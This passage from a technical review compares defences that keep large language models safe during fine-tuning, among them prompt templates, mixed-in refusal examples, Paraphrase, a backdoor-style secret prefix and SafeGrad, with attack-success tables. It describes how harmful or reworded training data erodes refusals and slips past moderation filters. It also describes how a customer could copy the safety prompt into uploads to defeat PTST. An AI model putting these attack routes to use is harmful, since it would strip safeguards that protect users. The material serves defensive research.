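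Other work confirms that the effect of fine-tuning on safety depends heavily on the base model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared four model families after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added or selected parameters instead of the whole network. On average across the models, safety moved in no consistent direction. Gemma, Google's open-weight family, got worse in all 11 categories of harm, Mistral's results varied the most, and Llama was the most stable across methods. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that the effect of defences also depended on the model's architecture and its prior safety training. These results are a reason not to assume that a figure for one model will hold for another, though neither paper tested PTST.

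### The fine-tuning task

Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on two datasets unrelated to school maths.

ChatDoctor contains about 100,000 real conversations between patients and doctors from an online consultation website. Training ran for three epochs at a peak learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The measure of usefulness was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the model's reply with that of the human doctor's reply to the same patient. A high score means the reply resembles the doctor's, but it doesn't establish that the advice is correct.

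OpenOrca is much broader, pairing questions from a large collection of language tasks with step-by-step answers written by ChatGPT or GPT-4. The researchers trained on 600,000 of its 4.2 million examples for one epoch, also at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, then tested the model on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions. In the next table, every model is again tested with Meta's safety prompt, and PTST means training with chat:vanilla.

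| Task and measure | Untuned | PTST | Matched chat:llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor, DirectHarm4 ASR | 1.05% | 1.50% | 3.75% |
| ChatDoctor, AdvBench ASR | 0.00% | 0.04% | 1.71% |
| ChatDoctor, BERTScore | 0.826 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| OpenOrca, DirectHarm4 ASR | 0.75% | 2.50% | 21.50% |
| OpenOrca, AdvBench ASR | 0.00% | 0.19% | 2.69% |
| OpenOrca, ARC-Easy accuracy | 34.58% | 66.04% | 52.95% |
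| OpenOrca, ARC-Challenge accuracy | 20.05% | 46.84% | 40.53% |

Fine-tuning on the medical data did little damage to safety with either choice of templates. With PTST, the model stayed about as safe as before, and with matched templates, its ASR on DirectHarm4 rose by less than three points. BERTScore was the same to three decimal places with both choices. But fine-tuning changed that score by only 0.02, so a small loss of skill would hardly show up in it.

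The OpenOrca result is the most favourable to PTST in the study. Matched templates raised the ASR from 0.75% to 21.50%, while it was 2.50% with PTST. PTST was also more accurate than matched templates, by 13 points on ARC-Easy and six on ARC-Challenge. Following the usual advice to match templates would have made the model less safe than the untuned one and also less accurate on ARC-Easy, where the untuned model scored 63.05% with the Alpaca template.

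Two features of the set-up may have helped. Some OpenOrca examples come with their own system prompt, which chat:vanilla kept, so the model trained on many different system prompts and could have become better at working under an unfamiliar one. The ARC questions also differ from the training data, so no template matches the training conditions as closely as when both training and testing use GSM8K. The scoring adds some noise, because an answer counts only if the model ends with a set phrase followed by its choice. The untuned model's low score under the safety prompt could be partly due to its not using that phrase.

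The choice among training templates without a safety prompt still mattered. Training with chat:alpaca on OpenOrca and serving with Meta's prompt kept the ASR at 0.75%, the same as before fine-tuning, but ARC-Easy accuracy was 55.68%, again well below the best untuned score. Lyu and colleagues describe training with chat:vanilla and serving with chat:llama as a solid choice across tasks, and on these figures it was the only PTST pair that improved the model on every task.

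The OpenOrca run also suggests that a low learning rate doesn't always preserve refusals. It lasted one epoch at a fifth of the GSM8K learning rate, yet the model trained and tested with chat:vanilla reached an ASR of 36.25%, more than three times the ASR after GSM8K training. This may be because the OpenOrca run used 600,000 varied examples. The ChatDoctor run had the same peak learning rate as the OpenOrca run and reduced safety far less, but it also differed in subject, method and amount of data, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

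### The length of training

Stopping early did not match PTST on GSM8K with Llama 2-Chat. Lyu and colleagues checked whether this also held for GPT-3.5. Because GPT-3.5 had too little left to learn from GSM8K for a useful comparison, they fine-tuned it on random samples of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 problems from Orca-Math, a more varied set of 200,000 word problems. They still measured accuracy on the GSM8K test questions, and used GPT-4 to extract the final answer from each reply because Orca-Math has no fixed answer format.

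At all three training-set sizes, PTST had a lower ASR on DirectHarm4 than training and testing with chat:vanilla or with chat:llama, at similar accuracy. Using matched templates on a quarter of the data is therefore still less safe than using PTST on all of it. The result extends the comparison to a second model and to more varied problems. The experiment varied the amount of data but kept the learning rate fixed.

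### The safety prompt

Many deployers will want a safety prompt shorter than Meta's, so Lyu and colleagues tried two other system prompts on GSM8K with Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5. One, chat:llama-short, keeps only the opening of Meta's prompt, ending with the instruction to answer "as helpfully as possible, while being safe". The other, chat:mpt, is MosaicML's default system prompt, which describes a helpful and honest assistant.

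Like Meta's full prompt, both prompts failed to preserve safety when they were used in training as well as at inference. When the model was trained with chat:vanilla, using either prompt at inference preserved safety and kept much of the accuracy gain. The length of the safety prompt therefore doesn't appear to be critical.

The result for chat:mpt is surprising because that prompt never mentions safety or harm. Chat:alpaca doesn't either, and adding it only at test time had made Llama 2-Chat less safe. Chat:mpt describes a helpful and honest assistant, whereas chat:alpaca introduces a task and puts headings around the user's message. It's unclear which difference matters, so an owner who writes a new safety prompt should test it before relying on it. The safest assumption is that the prompt should plainly tell the model to refuse harmful requests.

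Lyu and colleagues also tested breaking the PTST rule by training with Meta's full safety prompt and then serving the model with chat:llama-short or chat:mpt. Safety dropped noticeably on both Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5, so changing the prompt's wording after training is a poor substitute for leaving the safety prompt out of training. On Llama 2-Chat, only In-context Defense, which includes a sample refusal, had preserved safety after such a switch.

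A team might end up with different training and test templates without planning to, for example by training with its current production prompt, safety instructions included, and later shortening that prompt in service. The team would still not have PTST's protection, because the training examples had already paired safety instructions with ordinary answers.

The Mistral experiment used Meta's safety prompt instead of the shorter one that Mistral AI published and recommends for its own model, so there is no measured result for Mistral AI's prompt.

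### How far to trust single runs

Lyu and colleagues repeated fine-tuning with different random seeds only for Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K. The ChatDoctor figures are averages over five seeds, but the seeds changed only how replies were sampled from one trained model, so the figures don't show how much results would vary between training runs. The GPT-3.5, Mistral and OpenOrca results come from single runs because of the computing time required. One epoch on the OpenOrca sample took more than 100 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for each template.

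Large gaps in ASR are still safe to rely on. Across the three seeds of the main experiment, the DirectHarm4 ASR of the chat-template pairs had a standard deviation of at most about four points, and for most pairs it was much smaller. The gaps between 4.50% and 27.00% on GPT-3.5 and between 2.50% and 21.50% after OpenOrca are several times larger. An owner can't learn anything useful from the order of two low figures, such as 1.50% and 0.70% on ChatDoctor.

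The models' age is the more serious limit. All three date from 2023, and their makers have since replaced them with models that had different safety training. The problem persists in newer models. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that harmless instruction data raised harmfulness scores in several of 11 categories.

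### PTST on Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) compared PTST with other defences on three newer chat models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. They studied what happens when harmless training examples all ask for answers in the same style. For each of six styles, they prepared 10,000 ordinary instructions, for example by adding "Create a list to" or "Write a poem to" at the start. They also fine-tuned on Dolly and Alpaca.

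Each model received 2,134 harmful requests from seven public lists, and GPT-4o judged the answers. For the style experiments, the requests were rewritten to match the style of the training data, so a model trained to produce lists received harmful requests for lists. For Dolly and Alpaca, the requests were left unchanged.

The table shows the change in ASR from the original model, in percentage points. "Ordinary" means fine-tuning with no defence.

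| Training data | Qwen ordinary | Qwen PTST | Llama ordinary | Llama PTST | Gemma ordinary | Gemma PTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | +29.5 | +37.6 | +41.6 | +11.2 | +33.8 | −1.4 |
| Alpaca | +17.8 | +15.3 | +4.8 | −4.5 | −0.3 | −3.6 |
| Lists | +26.9 | +22.0 | +28.0 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −3.7 |
| Poems | +29.1 | +22.7 | +39.4 | +11.2 | +28.2 | +2.1 |
| News stories | +39.7 | +40.5 | +34.2 | +17.2 | +1.6 | −13.4 |
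| Code | +11.4 | +9.6 | +36.0 | −4.0 | +2.9 | −4.0 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | −10.8 | +13.2 | −26.8 | +16.0 | −8.2 |

On Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, PTST gave a lower ASR than ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset, often by a wide margin. On Qwen2.5, it never lowered ASR by more than seven points, and after fine-tuning on Dolly, ASR was eight points higher with the safety prompt than without it. Qwen2.5 was the smallest of the three models, but the models also differ in many other ways, and Xiao and colleagues don't investigate why the prompt failed on it.

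These figures lack the baseline that the earlier experiments had. Xiao and colleagues don't state whether they measured the original model's ASR with the safety prompt. If they measured it without one, a negative figure may mean only that the fine-tuned model with a safety prompt is safer than the original without it. The study tests whether adding a safety prompt at inference repairs some of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. It can't test PTST's central claim, that leaving the prompt out of training is better than including it, because it has no model trained with the prompt. The paper doesn't give the prompt's wording, which makes the Qwen result harder to interpret.

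Legal documents were the hardest style. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's ASR by 56.7 points and Gemma's by 43.7, and with PTST the increases were still 31.0 and 30.9. But when Xiao and colleagues sent the unaltered harmful requests to the Llama model trained on legal documents, its ASR was only 0.1 points above the original model's with PTST, compared with 52.3 points above it without a defence. The safety prompt worked on requests phrased in the usual way but failed on many phrased like the training examples. PTST changes the text around the user's message from what the model saw in training, but the message itself can still look like a training example. An owner should include harmful requests written in the style of the task when measuring ASR.

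The safety prompt sometimes made the models less useful too. Xiao and colleagues measured this with a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length, rewriting its questions in the style of the training data. After training on lists, Llama's win rate rose by 8.6 points without a defence but by only 2.9 with PTST. After training on Shakespearean English, Gemma's rose by 2.2 points without a defence and fell by 8.2 with PTST. On Dolly the difference was negligible for all three models. Averaged over the three models and eight datasets, PTST ranked fifth for safety and sixth for usefulness among seven methods, including ordinary fine-tuning. Three of the four safer methods added refusals to the training data.

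The tests also included one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its ASR by only 6.3 points when the training data was news stories and 1.3 when it was legal documents. PTST reduced these increases to 4.0 and 0.5. The increases were too small to show whether PTST works for reasoning models. The largest open model that either study fine-tuned has 12 billion parameters, so an owner fine-tuning a much larger model would need to measure all three ASRs (untuned, PTST and matched).

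## Adding refusal examples, and the template they should carry

PTST leaves the training data unchanged. An owner can also mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, so that the model is still trained on refusals while it learns the new task.

Each safety example adds a term to the training objective that makes a refusal more likely after one harmful request in one template. Experiments are needed to find out how far the refusal carries over to other requests and templates. The owner therefore has to decide which harmful requests to include and which template to put them in.

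### Refusals in the training template

The simplest choice is to give the safety examples the same template as the task data. Lyu and colleagues tried this with Llama 2-Chat and GSM8K, as in their main experiment. They took 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers from a dataset Bianchi and colleagues published in 2023. Training used each maths problem six times and each safety example once, so safety examples made up only about 5% of the training examples.

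The table gives the ASR, in per cent, with and without the safety examples. Each figure comes from a single run. The last two columns are for GSM-Danger, a second set of harmful requests.

| Template pair | DirectHarm4, without | DirectHarm4, with | GSM-Danger, without | GSM-Danger, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat:vanilla:chat:vanilla | 11.00 | 0.25 | 22 | 14 |
| chat:alpaca:chat:alpaca | 46.42 | 1.25 | 41 | 13 |
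| chat:llama:chat:llama | 15.75 | 2.50 | 38 | 12 |
| chat:vanilla:chat:llama (PTST) | 1.83 | 0.75 | 5 | 4 |
| chat:alpaca:chat:llama (PTST) | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

On direct requests, the safety examples almost removed the problem, even with matched templates. The ASR on AdvBench was zero for every pair of chat templates. On DirectHarm4, the matched pair that had been worst without safety examples fell from 46.42% to 1.25%. PTST was still slightly safer than using chat:llama for both training and serving, at 0.75% against 2.50%, but that gap is only seven answers out of 400. The refusals don't seem to have reduced maths skill. The model that trained and served with chat:llama scored 34.27% on GSM8K, against an average of 33.51% without safety examples.

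Lyu and colleagues had reason to distrust this result, because most of the 2,483 requests are single sentences that ask outright for help with something harmful, and the requests in AdvBench and DirectHarm4 have the same form. They therefore made GSM-Danger, a set of 100 requests that begin as maths problems and end with a harmful request. One starts with the cost of beer for a party and ends by asking for a post that encourages drink-driving. Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-4 three GSM8K test problems at a time and had it write requests in the same style. They collected about 200 results and kept 100 that were harmful.

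The untuned model gave harmful answers to at most 4% of these requests with any chat template. After fine-tuning with chat:llama in both training and testing, the rate rose to 38%, and adding the safety examples lowered it to 12%. With PTST using chat:vanilla in training, the rate was 5% without safety examples and 4% with them. On these unfamiliar requests, leaving the safety prompt out of training therefore protected the model better than keeping it in and adding 2,483 refusals.

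With 100 requests and one run, the difference between 12% and 4% could be partly chance. The chat:alpaca results show a difference in the same direction, though, with 13% for the matched pair with safety examples added and 1% for PTST with or without them.

Every item in GSM-Danger ends with some version of one request, for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour, so the set tests a new framing but not new subjects. The requests also differ from the safety examples and resemble the task data. The model may fail on them because no safety example covered that form, or because it has learned to answer anything that opens like a maths problem. The resemblance probably matters, because Xiao and colleagues found that a safety prompt worked on plainly phrased requests but often failed on requests phrased like the training data.

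### How well a set of refusals covers new requests

No owner can list every way of asking for something harmful, and adding more general examples may not cover the requests left out. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was good advice, such as saving research data so that others can repeat a study. The models then applied the same advice to private data, such as that of a mobile app's users. A judge model rated 0.2% to 2.4% of their answers to privacy questions as misaligned before fine-tuning and 11.9% to 31.2% afterwards.

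Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce these figures, and neither did adding the 2,483 examples that Lyu and colleagues used. Adding good answers to privacy questions did reduce them. The experiment measured poor advice rather than failed refusals, and it did not vary the template. It still supports the point about coverage, because the safety examples helped only when they came from the area where the model went wrong.

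Mixing in safety examples can also be unreliable for ordinary harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues added randomly chosen ones to several fine-tuning tasks and got highly inconsistent results. They found that training on a request the model already refuses mainly reinforces that refusal, whereas training on one it wrongly answers gives a stronger correction. An owner could look for useful examples by sending harmful requests to a trial version of the fine-tuned model and keeping those it answers.

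### Refusals rewritten in the style of the task

The GSM-Danger results are a reason to make some safety examples look like the task data. Eiras and colleagues built a defence on this idea, called Paraphrase, for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. Such a company sees only the finished examples and cannot tell an honest customer from a malicious one. Eiras and colleagues found that a malicious customer could reword harmless task data so that the model became much more likely to follow harmful instructions. An automatic moderation filter flagged at most 0.61% of the reworded examples in any dataset.

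To apply Paraphrase, the company gives a second language model four of the customer's examples, along with a harmful request and its refusal. The second model rewrites the request and refusal in the customer's format and phrasing but keeps the content of the refusal. The company repeats this for each safety example and mixes the results into the customer's data.

Eiras and colleagues also started from the Bianchi dataset. They compared Paraphrase with two simpler methods, one that left the safety examples in the model's ordinary chat format and one that used only the 100 longest safety examples. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, in per cent, after training on the rewording that did the most damage to the open models. PIQA tests physical common sense, HellaSwag tests sentence completion, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The mixing rate was 50% for the Llama models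 and 10% for GPT-3.5.

| Model and task | No safety examples | Ordinary format | 100 longest | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, HellaSwag | 84.42 | 63.46 | 68.46 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 51.92 | 5.58 | 4.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, PIQA | 79.81 | 77.12 | 72.88 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B, PIQA | 65.00 | 54.62 | 75.58 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5, PIQA | 28.27 | 12.12 | Not tested | 0.00 |

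Safety examples in the ordinary format worked well on MMLU but hardly at all on PIQA with Llama 2-Chat. With Paraphrase, no model gave harmful answers to more than one of the 520 requests. A mixing rate of only 1% kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% in most of the PIQA tests on Llama 2-Chat. Ordinary-format examples never brought the ASR in the hardest case below 40%, even at a mixing rate of 50%.

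Adding refusals in the wrong format can make a model less safe. When Eiras and colleagues combined three rewordings in one dataset, adding safety examples in the ordinary format raised the ASR on AdvBench from 7.50% to 27.88%. They call the increase surprising and do not explain it. With Paraphrase, the ASR was zero.

The case for Paraphrase is weaker when the owner's data are benign. With each task's recommended format, Llama 2-Chat's ASR on AdvBench was already zero. On the second list of harmful questions, where the untuned model's ASR was 19%, safety examples in the ordinary format lowered the ASR to 0% after HellaSwag and 3% after MMLU and PIQA. With Paraphrase, it was 19% after HellaSwag, 9% after MMLU and 11% after PIQA. Eiras and colleagues describe Paraphrase as consistently safer than the alternatives, which is true of the reworded data but not of these runs.

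The method's effect on task accuracy varied. On honest data, Llama 2-Chat scored 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points lower with Paraphrase than without safety examples, but on PIQA Llama 3 8B scored about seven points higher and GPT-3.5 about two. The company may have to rewrite the whole safety dataset for each customer, and Eiras and colleagues warn that a customer could write examples to sabotage the rewriting. An owner who fine-tunes one model on their own data avoids the risk of sabotage and needs to rewrite the dataset only once. They could add some refusals in the ordinary format and some in the style of the task, to cover both plain requests and requests like those in GSM-Danger, though Eiras and colleagues did not test that mixture.

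### A corrective line in the system prompt

Eiras and colleagues also checked whether a prompt at serving time could replace the safety examples. Some of their rewordings trained the model to play an obedient role, so they added a line to the system prompt forbidding that role. They tested it on Llama 2-Chat models they had fine-tuned on PIQA without safety examples.

The line helped little. For the hardest rewording, the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 79.81% to 72.13%. For the other two, it fell from 64.42% to 59.23% and from 8.27% to 7.73%.

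This test resembles PTST because the line appeared only at serving. But a single sentence about a role is much weaker than Meta's safety prompt, and the training data was designed to weaken refusals. The result is good evidence that an owner can't repair such a model with a short correction. It doesn't show how well a full safety prompt would have worked.

### Refusals with a secret prefix

Safety examples can also carry text that no task example has. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, proposed this for the same kind of company, one that fine-tunes models on customers' data and then serves them. The company generates a secret prefix of 150 random tokens and puts it before the system prompt in each safety example, leaving the customer's examples unchanged. When serving the model, it adds the same prefix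 before the system prompt of every request, harmful or not.

With k for the secret prefix and the other symbols as in the earlier formula, training minimises the sum of two parts:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ) + Σⱼ −log p(aⱼ | k sⱼ, uⱼ; θ + Δθ)

The first sum runs over the customer's examples and the second over the safety examples. Only the second contains k, so the model learns to connect k with refusing harmful requests. Wang and colleagues took the idea from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger in a small part of the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. Here the company plants k as the trigger, and it leads the model to refuse harmful requests.

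They tested the method under harsh conditions, fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples and only 11 safety examples, one for each prohibited use in the list by Qi and colleagues. They then sent the models 275 other requests from that list. An answer counted as harmful unless it contained one of a set of phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". Matching phrases can count safe answers as harmful and harmful answers as safe, so the percentages are comparable with each other but not with those from a GPT-4 judge.

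| Safety examples in training | Prefix at serving | Llama 2-Chat 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | No | 3.27 | 5.45 |
| None | No | 94.91 | 75.64 |
| 11, without the prefix | No | 34.91 | 60.00 |
| 11, without the prefix | Yes | 33.09 | Not reported |
| 11, with the prefix | No | 26.18 | Not reported |
| 11, with the prefix | Yes | 3.64 | 14.91 |

The prefix had to be present both in the safety examples and at serving. Adding it only at serving made almost no difference, as one would expect of random tokens the model has never seen. Using it in the safety examples but dropping it at serving left the ASR at 26.18%. With the prefix in both places, 11 refusal examples brought Llama 2-Chat's ASR almost back to its original level. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASR fell greatly but remained well above its original level.

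The choice of requests mattered here too. When Wang and colleagues picked the 11 requests at random from a set of 55 instead of taking one from each category, Llama 2-Chat's ASR was 7.64% instead of 3.64%. With requests written by a language model, it was 20.73%. The default safety examples came from the same list as the test requests, so they covered the test unusually well. Wang and colleagues did not include a test like GSM-Danger, in which the harmful requests take an unfamiliar form.

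Wang and colleagues also tried prefixes that carry a meaning. Meta's safety prompt for Llama 2 gave an attack success rate of 7.64%, and a prompt GPT-4 wrote for a similar purpose gave 7.27%. They suggest that random tokens work better because they are so unusual that the model easily learns to treat them as a signal. Random tokens are also harder to guess, which matters because a hostile customer who knew the prefix could put it in their own training data and break its connection with refusals.

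The method also worked on harmless data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on 1,000 examples of summarising dialogues or writing database queries, with 55 safety examples that carried the prefix. Without safety examples, the ASR rose from 3.27% to 6.55% after the summaries and to 8.73% after the queries. With them, it was 0.73% for both, lower than before fine-tuning. The task scores, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.45 for summaries and from 0.95 to 0.92 for queries. The experiment did not test safety examples without the prefix, so the prefix may not account for all of the improvement.

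All of these methods need a source of refusals, and model makers rarely release the data from their own safety training. Wang and colleagues had the original Llama 2-Chat write the refusals. *GR-SAP* (2026) treats this kind of data as a general substitute for the unreleased data. The owner collects requests, records the original model's answers and mixes the pairs into the task data. The refusals can only be as good as the original model's, so an owner who starts from a model like Mistral 7B would have to check the answers and discard the harmful ones.

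### How the three methods differ

PTST, the secret prefix and Paraphrase make different choices about which text surrounds which examples.

| Method | Task examples carry | Safety examples carry | Requests in service carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTST | A template without a safety prompt | Not required | The same template plus a safety prompt |
| Secret prefix | The customer's system prompt | The prefix, then the customer's system prompt | The prefix, then the customer's system prompt |
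| Paraphrase | The customer's format | An imitation of the customer's format | No added text |

PTST and the secret prefix both leave a piece of text out of the task examples, then put it before every request in service. The model never trains on ordinary answers that follow this text, so fine-tuning has less chance to weaken its effect. The maker's training already makes a chat model more careful when it sees a safety prompt, so PTST needs no refusals in the data, but it depends on how well the starting model refuses. The secret prefix is random and means nothing to the model until the safety examples give it a meaning, so it depends much more on the refusals that the owner supplies.

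Both methods also require control of the prompt once the model is deployed. Removing the safety prompt after PTST exposes the damage again, and removing the secret prefix had a similar effect in Wang and colleagues' test. Paraphrase changes only the training data, so it doesn't require this control and should work better than the other two for an owner who publishes the weights. However, anyone who downloads the model can still use a different format or train it further.

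An owner can combine methods, but few researchers have tested combinations. Lyu and colleagues combined PTST with safety examples in the training template, and this was at least as safe as PTST alone on both DirectHarm4 and GSM-Danger. They also write that PTST can be combined with other defences, including the secret prefix, by adding a safety prompt in service, but they did not test this. Eiras and colleagues did not combine Paraphrase with a safety prompt or a secret prefix. That combination would be worth trying, since training on refusals in the style of the task might lead the model to refuse the requests that got past the safety prompt in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

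When Wang and colleagues used Meta's safety prompt as the prefix, they in effect combined PTST with refusals that carry the serving prompt. The customer's examples had no safety prompt, but the refusals and every request in service did. The resulting 7.64% came from a model trained on harmful data, so it isn't clear how this version would compare with ordinary PTST on harmless data.

### The cost in needless refusals

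An owner using PTST has reasons both for and against putting the safety prompt on the refusal examples. With the prompt, the model practises refusing in the setting users will meet. But the prompt would then appear in training only before refusals, and the model might start refusing harmless requests whenever it sees the prompt. Wang and colleagues, who used a random prefix, found that their models scored almost as well on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation as models that had the same harmful training and no defence. Those tests are not designed to catch needless refusals. To check for them, an owner would need harmless questions that sound dangerous.

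Eiras and colleagues did ask such questions. Models trained on PIQA with Paraphrase typically refused more of them than models trained with the other kinds of safety examples. All the fine-tuned models refused fewer than the untuned Llama 2-Chat, so the extra refusals would matter more if the starting model were less cautious.

Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers, can reduce refusals of harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training on harmful requests alone with training on equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless ones phrased like attacks. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the mix reduced refusals of plain harmless requests from 32–36% to 14–17%. But the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, rose from 2.1% to 5.1% when the harmful requests were the hardest for the model, and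 from 3.1% to 7.9% when they were chosen at random. The study covers safety training, so the figures are likely to differ when fine-tuning for a task.

Harmless look-alikes added to a PTST run also need a template. If they carry the safety prompt, the training data again contain ordinary answers after that prompt, which PTST is meant to avoid. Putting both the refusals and the look-alikes in the training template prevents this and is the closest choice to the combination that Lyu and colleagues tested.

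## When the training data contain harmful examples

Most of the results favouring PTST come from fine-tuning on harmless data, which developers can't always count on having. A company that trains on its own support conversations may include a few in which a user asked for something dangerous and got it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers has to work with whatever they upload.

### From harmless to hostile data

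Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe these situations with one number, p, the share of training examples that are harmful. A harmful example usually pairs a harmful request with an answer that complies. If p is zero, the run is ordinary benign fine-tuning. A small p is often accidental, because developers gather examples in the course of their work and do not, or cannot, filter them. Huang and colleagues think this happens more often than deliberate attacks.

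Some people build training data specifically to weaken refusals, and p describes such data poorly. Every example may be harmful, as in the 100 that Wang and colleagues used to test their secret prefix. The data may also contain almost nothing that a moderation filter would flag, as with the reworded task data of Eiras and colleagues.

Even a modest share of harmful examples does a lot of damage to a model's safety. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports results for Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, a mix of GSM8K problems and harmful examples. The model's harmful score (this literature's name for ASR) was 2.2% with no harmful examples, 16.2% when they made up 10% of the data, 57.3% at 30% and 71.3% at 50%. Maths accuracy fell only from 41.1% to 37.1% over the same range, so a developer who checked only task accuracy would have had little warning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*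 (2026) also reports high task accuracy and badly weakened refusals for Qwen2.5 7B on three tasks, each with 10% harmful data.

### Why harmful examples strain PTST

Maths problems contain no harmful requests, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model to answer such requests. It weakens refusals as a side effect, and in the earlier results much of this weakening appears only when the test template resembles the training template.

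Harmful examples directly train the model to comply with harmful requests. PTST changes the system prompt between training and deployment, but harmful requests look much the same in both, so the model may keep complying under the new template.

Huang and colleagues report that as a Llama 2 model learned its harmful training examples, its error also fell on harmful examples it had never seen. Training on sentiment data alone had little such effect. The model trained on harmful examples was learning to comply in general, not just with the requests in its training data.

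Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured the cosine similarity between the direction in which the customer's data push the weights and the direction in which a set of refusals push them. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.02 with harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. These values are small, but their sign matters because training repeats the step hundreds of times. Neither group varied the template, so these measurements don't show directly that compliance carries over from one template to another.

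### Who controls the template in a fine-tuning service

Most research on harmful training data assumes that a provider, such as OpenAI, fine-tunes its own chat model on a customer's examples and hosts the result.

According to Huang and colleagues, customers choose the data but not the training algorithm or its settings. The provider can filter or alter the data, and it controls deployment. Providers don't usually repeat the safety training after each fine-tuning job, since this would cost too much and might undo some of what the customer paid for. A hostile customer may even want harmful answers, to get the provider into trouble. The answers come from the provider's servers, so the provider can hardly deny responsibility.

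PTST assumes that a well-meaning owner controls the prompt, and Lyu and colleagues do not address malicious model creators. In a fine-tuning service, the provider and the customer share the owner's role. The customer may write the system prompts for both the training examples and the later requests. If the provider leaves both to the customer, PTST is only advice, which a hostile customer will ignore. PTST protects the model only if the provider's software adds the safety prompt to every request and keeps it out of the training examples.

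A customer who knows the wording of the safety prompt could still get around PTST by copying it into the uploaded examples, so that the same prompt is used in training and deployment. Even with harmless maths data, using the safety prompt in both places was far less safe than PTST. Harmful examples would probably widen the gap. I know of no test of this, but a provider shouldn't wait for one before searching uploads for the prompt and deleting it, or keeping the wording private, as Wang and colleagues do with their prefix.

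### PTST on a small, gentle training run

Yi and colleagues compared their defence, SafeGrad, with existing ones, including PTST. They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on 1,000 examples for ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The main task was SST2, which involves classifying the opinion in a sentence as positive or negative. The harmful examples came from an enriched version of BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers labelled for safety. They then sent each model 1,000 harmful BeaverTails requests and counted the answers that Llama Guard 3 marked unsafe.

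Four of the defences used 100 trusted safety examples. Besides simple mixing and the secret prefix, these were Lisa and SafeGrad. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on refusals, with a penalty that stops the weights from moving far in either phase. SafeGrad compares the two directions described above at every step. If they conflict, it removes from the customer's update the part that opposes the refusals:

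g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

Here g_user is the gradient from the customer's data and g_align the gradient from the safety examples. PTST used no safety examples at all.

The table gives the ASR of Gemma 3 4B, in per cent, by the share of harmful examples. The last column is accuracy on SST2, averaged over the five shares.

| Method | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Accuracy |
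|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.90 | 51.00 | 53.00 | 54.10 | 53.80 | 94.29 |
| Safety examples | 3.10 | 16.70 | 24.20 | 32.70 | 37.50 | 94.22 |
| Lisa | 13.10 | 26.80 | 36.50 | 43.30 | 44.50 | 94.08 |
| Secret prefix | 5.00 | 11.10 | 17.00 | 20.20 | 22.50 | 93.58 |
| PTST | 3.70 | 7.30 | 13.60 | 14.20 | 19.70 | 93.39 |
| SafeGrad | 3.30 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 4.40 | 4.20 | 93.71 |

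PTST did better than every earlier defence at every share of harmful examples except the lowest, where adding safety examples did slightly better. It lost about one point of accuracy. But its ASR grew more than fivefold between the 5% and 25% shares, while SafeGrad's hardly changed. One would expect PTST's ASR to grow this way if the model learns something from harmful examples that a new template only partly hides.

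PTST's ASR also varied less across models than the secret prefix's. Averaged over the five shares, PTST's ASR was 16.26% on Llama 3 8B and 9.82% on Qwen2.5 7B. The prefix had a lower ASR on Llama 3, at 6.04%, but reached 42.14% on Qwen2.5, close to the 45.52% of plain fine-tuning.

### PTST in the SPARD experiments

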